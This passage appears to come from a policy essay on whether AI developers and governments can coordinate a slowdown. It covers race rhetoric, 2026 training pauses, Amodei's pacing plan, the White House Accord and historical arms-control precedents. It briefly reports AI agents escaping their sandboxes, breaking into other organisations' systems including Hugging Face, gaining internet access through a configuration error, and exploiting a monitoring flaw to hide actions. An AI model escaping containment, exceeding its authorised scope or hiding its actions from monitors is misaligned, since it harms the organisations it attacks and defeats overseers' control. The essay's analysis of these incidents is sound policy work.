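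### Whether the United States and China are racing

American officials describe the contest with China as a race. The government's AI Action Plan begins by declaring that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an article by two law professors on the legal website Lawfare, collects similar statements. Vice President JD Vance warned that if America paused, it might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. The view is not confined to one party, as the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer has also said that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere.

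Chinese policy also aims at leadership but uses different language. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI, but no date for reaching AGI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. However, official statements are weak evidence of what a government is building in secret, and DeepSeek's founder has said his company's goal is AGI.

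Arbel and Tokson argue that "race" is the wrong description. They write that there is no finish line and that a lead doesn't last because knowledge spreads. OpenAI built its success on the transformer, which Google had published. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 four months after OpenAI's o1 had shown that the approach worked. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own. A leader that goes faster may therefore speed up its followers too.

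They acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Those depend on factories and manufacturing experience that are hard to copy. They think self-improving AI systems could also create a lasting lead, but only if the returns to self-improvement were exponential, and they expect hardware and electricity to limit self-improvement.

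Their other argument is that talk of a race helps to create one. Each government sees the other's investment as a threat and responds with more of its own, which then looks like proof that the threat was real. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that the language of an arms race could undermine cooperation on AI. In domestic politics, Senator Ted Cruz and technology lobbyists have used this language to argue against regulating American companies.

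The usual reply is that China will keep going whatever Americans call the contest. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. A lead can also help a country even if the race has no finish line, for example in a war or cyberattack that happens while the lead lasts. And a race that began with rhetoric is real once both sides are investing because of it, since if one government then stopped talking about a race, the other would still see its data centres.

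But the spread of knowledge also weakens Bessent's argument. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American advances, an American slowdown would slow them too, though it wouldn't stop them. How much time a cautious leader has depends on how much of China's progress comes from American research. That share is also the unmeasured quantity in Gan's model of a joint pause.

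## Attempts to slow down, from 2023 to the end of 2026

Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have made several attempts to slow AI development or prepare to slow it. Each is a rough test of whether competitors can slow down together. An attempt passes this test only if a developer slows down because its rivals have agreed to do the same or have already done so. A developer that stops for its own reasons shows only that it can stop without serious harm to itself.

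### Three public appeals

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of new technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and they wanted governments to impose it if the developers did not quickly agree. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI the same year.

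No developer paused. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he meant this as a criticism of the letter, not a concession to it. The appeal was not enough, but its failure is poor evidence about whether developers would have kept an agreement, because nobody had drafted one and a laboratory that stopped would have had no assurance that the others would too.

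Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would have had no good use for the time. That year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to a significant degree. He compares research on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But the signatories of the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause wanted developers and outside experts to write shared safety protocols during that time and governments to build up oversight, neither of which required a stronger model.

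The Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. The statement showed how widely people shared the worry, but it defined no threshold at which the ban would begin and named nobody to enforce it.

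Many of their senior staff did sign *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by employees of frontier companies. The first 1,171 signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The signatories said that competitive pressure discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

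OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. In June, Anthropic had become the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a mechanism to coordinate a global pause.

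A company gives up nothing by endorsing a request for tools that do not exist, but a public statement can still make rivals more confident that others would hold back, which matters in a trust dilemma. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because he thought the statement would help make it common knowledge that coordination might be needed. He also wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government became involved.

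### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training in 2026, though not because of the appeals. In several incidents that year, AI agents that developers were training or testing escaped their restricted environments and broke into other organisations' computers. The most serious break-in was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer, while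 smaller runs continued, and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI slowed the development of its Astra model after finding that it might be able to attack well-protected computer systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

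In September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before restarting on 1 October, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and it fixed the flaws they found. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Late in September, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

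The table sets these pauses beside what rivals released. The release dates come from Hindustan Times, 9to5Mac, Bloomberg, Reuters, AFP and 9to5Google.

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Rivals' releases meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and signs of danger in Astra | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | In August: Meta's Muse Glimmer, xAI's Grok 4.6, an experimental DeepSeek V4 Flash |
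| OpenAI: parts of Astra's development and release | Its own tests of Astra's cyber capabilities | 7 August to 3 September, when the rollout began | The same three, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement-learning environments and external cyber evaluations | Followed incidents in its own tests | Several weeks, reported on 31 August | Muse Glimmer and Grok 4.6, if the pause covered mid-August |
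| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A research model's access to the internet | 20 September to 1 October | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5; Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own safety tests | Open-ended, from late September | Gemini 4 Argon |

### Whether anyone slowed because a rival did

Every pause in the table followed something a developer had found in its own systems. None came from an agreement between developers, and no developer is known to have made its pause depend on what a rival did.

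*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed a five-step scheme for agreed pauses. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research. The other developers are told, and they pause related research too. Researchers then analyse the danger and put precautions in place, and the paused work resumes only when it meets a safety threshold. OpenAI did most of this alone in 2026, when it stopped, made repairs and set its own conditions for restarting. Its rivals knew about the Hugging Face attack, but no agreement required them to stop as well.

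Anthropic's summer pause comes closest to a response to OpenAI's slowdown. Amodei thinks every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, so the attack may have influenced Anthropic's decision. But Anthropic's own similar, less severe incidents could have been reason enough. Even if the attack did contribute, Anthropic was reacting to a danger that both companies faced rather than to OpenAI's slowdown.

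The releases also don't show that rivals took advantage of the pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began, but building and testing a model takes much longer than that, so Anthropic had almost certainly planned the launch already. Researchers would need rivals' training schedules from before and after a pause to find out whether the rivals sped up, slowed down or did nothing in response.

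The pauses were also short compared with the leads that developers hold. Eleven days is less than a quarter of the about seven weeks for which the median model led Epoch AI's index, so OpenAI could reasonably have expected to keep most of its position. But the pauses affected research as well as releases. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pauses are therefore good evidence that a leading company can interrupt research for a few weeks to fix a specific fault, but weak evidence that it could go slower for the extra "year or two" that Amodei hopes for.

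Rivals also had to take OpenAI's word that it was safe to restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, the organisations said they had not verified the fixes.

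### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two training pauses. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

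By pacing, he means giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and having outsiders confirm that they have done so. He does not mean that they should stop training. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes work under a similar arrangement, with government supervisors among their staff.
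2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledges that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China in the essay, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

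Anthropic committed only to the first step. That step makes a company easier to check, but a company can let evaluators in and still continue at full speed. The second and third steps limit speed, but they depend on other companies and on governments.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal within 48 hours. The commentator Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

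Altman's promise is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer matching another's restraint. Amodei calls this kind of competition over safety a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way it works. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But OpenAI matched a commitment to outside scrutiny, which reduces a developer's lead much less than a commitment to slower research would.

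### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic kept part of its promise within five weeks. By 15 October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what was redacted.

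Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication because they feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangements but thinks they fall short of the employee-like access the companies promised.

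Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators could help keep pacing stable if they let rivals find out quickly when a company speeds up. METR's staff may be well placed to notice a secret acceleration at Anthropic. But Anthropic describes their publication rights in terms of risks, incidents and company practices, and it is unclear whether these include the speed of research. If they do not, or if other developers' evaluators have weaker rights, a rival might not learn of an acceleration until the next release.

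### The White House Accord and Trump's refusal

President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down within days of Amodei's essay. He called the fear of AI a "hoax", said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to the New Indian Express. Any president also has an economic reason to be cautious about a slowdown, because roughly 40 percent of the stock market's value is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios.

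On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page named after the term that the administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of oversight that each company promised to set up:

- controls that monitor its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers
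- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary and has no common auditor or testing method. It sets no limit on the speed of research, so it would not slow developers in Gan's model. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the signatories as accepting that it might later make sense to write the accord's steps into law.

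The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and they could use those meetings to discuss pacing if the government allowed it. For now, though, the government wants America to continue to lead. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy toward that goal. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

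The administration has nevertheless restricted particular models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. The government can therefore hold back a finished model, but it has not used that power to impose a common rule on research.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed at their summit in late September to hold a dialogue on AI and create a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The White House expected the next exchange by November. It gave no date for opening the channel, and the two sides had not settled which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’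 for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States had begun the work by establishing an AI dialogue with China. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik mentioned no session between the two governments, so the speech is not evidence that they had met since the summit.

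Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations currently allow. He says China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up.

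An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit either side's research. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the two countries also use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. A later agreement to slow down would need this preparation, even if neither government wants such an agreement now.

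### Whether a slower pace would protect the leaders

Several critics suspect that companies asking for a slower pace are protecting their own position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that expensive rules would crush new companies and leave established ones with less competition.

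How much rules to slow AI development favor the leading companies depends on the rule. Audits and risk reports have large fixed costs, which are harder for a small company to bear. A speed limit that applies only to the most capable models would instead help smaller developers, because they could catch up while the leaders waited. If every company had to slow down in the same proportion, the leaders would stay ahead, and Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". Exempting developers far behind the frontier would meet much of the objection, but it would also let more competitors reach the frontier, and in most of the formal models having more competitors makes a race more dangerous.

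### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement between AI companies to slow down could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading AI companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, customers could argue that the agreement broke this law.

A concern for safety may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to compete on price when bidding for work, arguing that such competition would lead to inferior engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law does not let competitors justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable.

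The law leaves several other routes open. A company can pause on its own, and competitors can jointly ask Congress to regulate them. If Congress set a speed limit, they would have to obey it and would need no agreement among themselves. Congress could also grant the antitrust waiver that the New Indian Express says is in Amodei's plan. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims over some government-sponsored voluntary agreements for national defence, although it is uncertain whether a slowdown would qualify. All of these routes except a pause by a single company need the government's help, so the legal obstacle is largely political.

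### The objection from China

To keep China from overtaking a slower America, Amodei would combine pacing with export controls on chips, tighter security and measures against copying American models. The New Indian Express sees a tension between asking the United States to slow down and asking it to widen its lead. It cites a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which, in one of four possible situations, the leading country pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. In that model, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but taking away its chips does not stop it.

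Chip controls could still give the leader more time, but they make an agreement harder to reach. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to restrain China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. If Chinese leaders share that view, they have little reason to join an agreement. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions in any case. If he is right, the United States could slow down without an agreement, but only while its lead lasted.

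### Enforcement, and what the developers want

Nobody who signed the July statement or the White House Accord faces a penalty for going too fast, and METR cannot order Anthropic to stop. In his November essay, Amodei therefore proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development in general. He would let states pass stricter rules in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

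Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts that audits and risk reports would have much force, because he thinks a company could meet a report's formal requirements while evading its purpose. A speed limit would be even harder to enforce. The New Indian Express points out that, from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering questions about recipes.

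Amodei still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Only the first of these reasons concerns rivals. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if all relevant parties took part. If he would not, competition explains only part of Anthropic's speed.

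## Past technologies that were restrained or raced

The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and their effects are still unclear. We know how attempts to restrain older technologies turned out, sometimes over fifty years. None of these technologies closely matches AI, so we need to ask why each attempt worked or failed and whether the same reason applies to AI.

### Why some technologies are easier to limit

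In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that whether countries that only want to be safe can avoid an arms race depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence. A country can protect itself without frightening others if defence has the advantage and the weapons look different, but if attack has the advantage and the weapons look the same, each country has to fear the worst when its neighbour arms, even if neither wants a war. AI for attack is hard to distinguish from AI for defence, since a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or break in. Whether AI gives attack the advantage depends largely on how decisive a short lead would be, which is disputed.

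*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) changes Jervis's second question to whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. This is harder if the two look alike, come from the same production process, operate in the same places or can be quickly converted from one to the other. Inspectors then need more access to detect cheating. The paper's other variable is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology can learn a lot about things the agreement doesn't cover, so governments are less willing to let them in.

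| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreement possible if countries check from outside or limit inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| They are hard to tell apart | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) | A "dead zone" in which agreements usually fail (cyber weapons, drones since 2006) |

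Vaynman and Volpe divide the history of 24 military technologies into 29 episodes and, by their own judgement, count 23 as strong support for their theory. Some of that support is weak. For example, motor vehicles count in the theory's favour because states never agreed to limit them, but the study's summary lists no attempt to reach such an agreement.

Technologies that changed over time are better evidence. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still took off from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

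Satellites developed in the opposite direction. Once spacecraft could dock with satellites to repair them, they could also sabotage them, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Relations between the superpowers also changed in those years, and spy satellites improved. But Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence report that attributes the clearer view of Soviet rockets to changes in the rockets. Engineers had changed the designs for their own purposes, which made one agreement easier and another harder. A new AI paradigm could also make an agreement easier or harder, even if it were no safer than the current one.

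### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues warned him that the altered bacteria might spread, and he postponed the experiment. Other researchers soon found easier ways to join DNA from different species. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or genes from animal viruses.

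The moratorium lasted about seven months, and no violation has come to light. In February 1975, about 140 participants met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed to postpone the most dangerous experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued binding guidelines for the research it funded.

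Several things made it easy to keep. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public money, and many of the researchers knew one another. The letter named particular experiments and announced a conference to decide what to do next. Researchers had little to gain by cheating, because they could get credit for a forbidden result only by publishing it. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, forbidden and permitted experiments were hard to tell apart, but the method had few uses and academic scientists already disclosed most of what they did.

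Commercial interest in recombinant DNA was just beginning during the moratorium. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, but Genentech, the first company built on it, was founded in 1976, and its insulin reached patients only in 1982, so nobody had to give up existing revenue. Companies later followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily, while Congress considered laws to bind them but passed none. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, as the danger came to seem smaller than researchers had feared. Scientists therefore never had to hold back for long despite large commercial rewards, as AI developers would.

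*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) cites the Asilomar moratorium on recombinant DNA research as one of many cases in which people slowed a valuable technology over safety or ethical concerns. The moratorium is a good precedent for a short, specific pause by the people doing the work. The 2023 open letter on AI asked for a similarly short pause, but most of its signatories would not have had to stop their own work. OpenAI's narrower pauses in 2026 were closer to Asilomar, but they applied to only one developer.

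### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Asilomar participants left biological weapons aside. A 1972 international convention had banned them but provided no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments strongly suspected a violation but learned the scale of the programme only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992. The United States had given up its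 own offensive programme in 1969, but there were no inspections to confirm this, and some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

Vaynman and Volpe put biological technology since 1953 in the dead zone, because weapons research looks like medical research and many industries use biotechnology. In 2001, the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, citing the two problems their theory predicts: inspections would not reliably catch cheats and could expose commercial and defence secrets.

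But the theory does not explain why chemical weapons turned out differently from biological ones. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology the same ratings as modern biotechnology, because both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has intrusive inspections, which the chemical industry helped limit to protect its trade secrets. Ratings of only "high" and "low" may hide the difference that mattered. For example, an army needs large amounts of a chemical weapon, while a small laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe.

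On this point, frontier AI is currently closer to chemical weapons, because training the largest models takes huge data centres that are hard to hide, though the work done inside them is much harder to see. An AI agreement that relied on each government's word would have the same weakness as the biological convention, and a government that thought its rival was cheating would have a reason to cheat too.

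### Nuclear energy in 1946 and 1968

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control all potentially dangerous nuclear activities. The authority would inspect every country, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before controls began, and it insisted on keeping its veto. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

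The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 succeeded where Baruch's plan had failed, although both had to deal with the fact that plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections anyway. Vaynman and Volpe think they did so because nuclear technology has so few uses that inspectors would learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear secrets for the Soviets, but they raised no wider military concern. They also thought inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

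Vaynman and Volpe rate nuclear technology the same from 1945 to 2020, so their variables cannot explain why Baruch's plan failed and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded. The two differed in who had to give something up. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open itself to inspection and stop trying to catch up while the United States still had its bombs. The 1968 treaty let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them and asked the rest not to build any. It limited the number of competitors, but the American–Soviet arms race continued.

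An AI agreement could follow either pattern. The United States and China might agree to keep other countries away from the frontier while still racing each other. This would reduce the number of competitors, which lowers the danger in most of the formal models, but it would not slow the leaders. If Washington instead asked Beijing to stop while America was ahead, Chinese leaders would have much the same objection as the Soviets did in 1946. Chinese state media have already raised it against Amodei's plan.

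Nuclear inspectors also missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, a member of the treaty, and uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. A nuclear agreement may survive a few such failures because a country usually needs years to build a useful arsenal. An AI agreement would have less room for error if one hidden system could give its owner a decisive lead or cause a catastrophe.

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail because it is hard to tell apart from civilian AI and because AI is so widely used. They suggest that governments regulate what countries do with AI instead of what AI they have, though countries could then respond only after the damage was done. Their forecast is probably too broad, because an agreement could cover only the largest training runs, just as the nuclear treaty restricts a few steps on the way to a bomb and not the use of nuclear physics.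 Few companies can afford such runs, so the agreement would affect only a small part of AI. Inspecting the runs would still be difficult, because the same data centres serve ordinary customers and hold valuable trade secrets.

### Substitutes for CFCs

Manufacturers used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985, British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later decided to eliminate CFCs, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

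It is disputed whether substitutes made this regulation possible or regulation produced the substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supported international limits in 1986, a year before the protocol. One explanation is that the company expected to profit from selling replacements and wanted a rule that would make everyone buy them. But DuPont had largely stopped looking for replacements around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed when regulation seemed likely again. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, believed the protocol encouraged companies to search for alternatives by assuring them that the market for CFCs would shrink.

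Both explanations are partly right. Regulation began with spray cans, which were an easy first step because cheap replacements already existed. For many other uses, companies knew of possible substitutes but had no reason to pay for developing them while CFCs stayed legal and cheap. Some users turned out not to need a new chemical. Electronics companies, for instance, learned to clean circuit boards with water or to make boards that needed no cleaning. A deadline, rather than DuPont's products, can explain those changes.

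Vaynman and Volpe's variables also fit CFCs, though they do not cover this case. Industry used CFCs widely, but they were chemically different from the permitted substitutes, and scientists could detect them in the air without entering a factory. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. The Montreal Protocol also made staying out less attractive by restricting trade in CFCs with countries outside it and helping poorer countries pay for the switch.

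The phase-out of CFCs supports the idea that a common rule can create demand for a safer technology that competition alone would not produce. It gives less reason to expect a safe substitute for frontier AI. Damage to the ozone layer was a side effect that no customer wanted, so a substitute only had to cool a refrigerator or clean a circuit board. With AI, the abilities that make a system valuable may also make it dangerous, and a substitute without them would be worth less. Some CFC replacements are themselves powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

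### How light water became the standard reactor

Most nuclear power stations use ordinary water, called light water, to cool the reactor and slow its neutrons. In the 1950s, this was one of several promising designs. Britain was building gas-cooled reactors, and Canada was developing one that used heavy water. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate.

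*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) attributes the success of light-water reactors to increasing returns, meaning that a technology improves as more people use it. The US Navy had chosen light water for submarines and paid for much of its early development, so the design had a head start when electricity companies began buying reactors. Each new plant gave engineers experience that made the next one easier to build.

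A simplified example shows how a better design can lose. Suppose the first reactor of type A costs 100, and the cost falls by 10 percent each time the number built doubles, so the eighth costs about 73. Type B's cost would start at 90 and fall at the same rate, to about 66 for the eighth. Once eight of type A exist, a company that needs one reactor will still choose A, because nobody has built the early reactors that would bring B's cost down. B would match A's current cost only with its fourth reactor, and by then A might be cheaper still.

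Cowan writes that light water reactors are considered inferior to other designs. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) says they blocked safer and more economical alternatives. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. These claims are hard to test because companies built far fewer of the other designs. Reactors that look safe and cheap at the design stage often develop problems in use, and several British gas-cooled plants suffered long delays.

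The choice of reactor also affected how well inspectors could work. Operators normally have to shut down a light-water reactor to change its fuel, which makes it easier for inspectors to notice if they remove fuel to extract plutonium for bombs. Operators can refuel some heavy-water and gas-cooled reactors without shutting them down. But light-water reactors need enriched uranium, and a country that can enrich uranium for fuel can also enrich it for weapons. The engineers' choice of a design for submarines influenced arms control for decades, though they were not trying to solve either problem.

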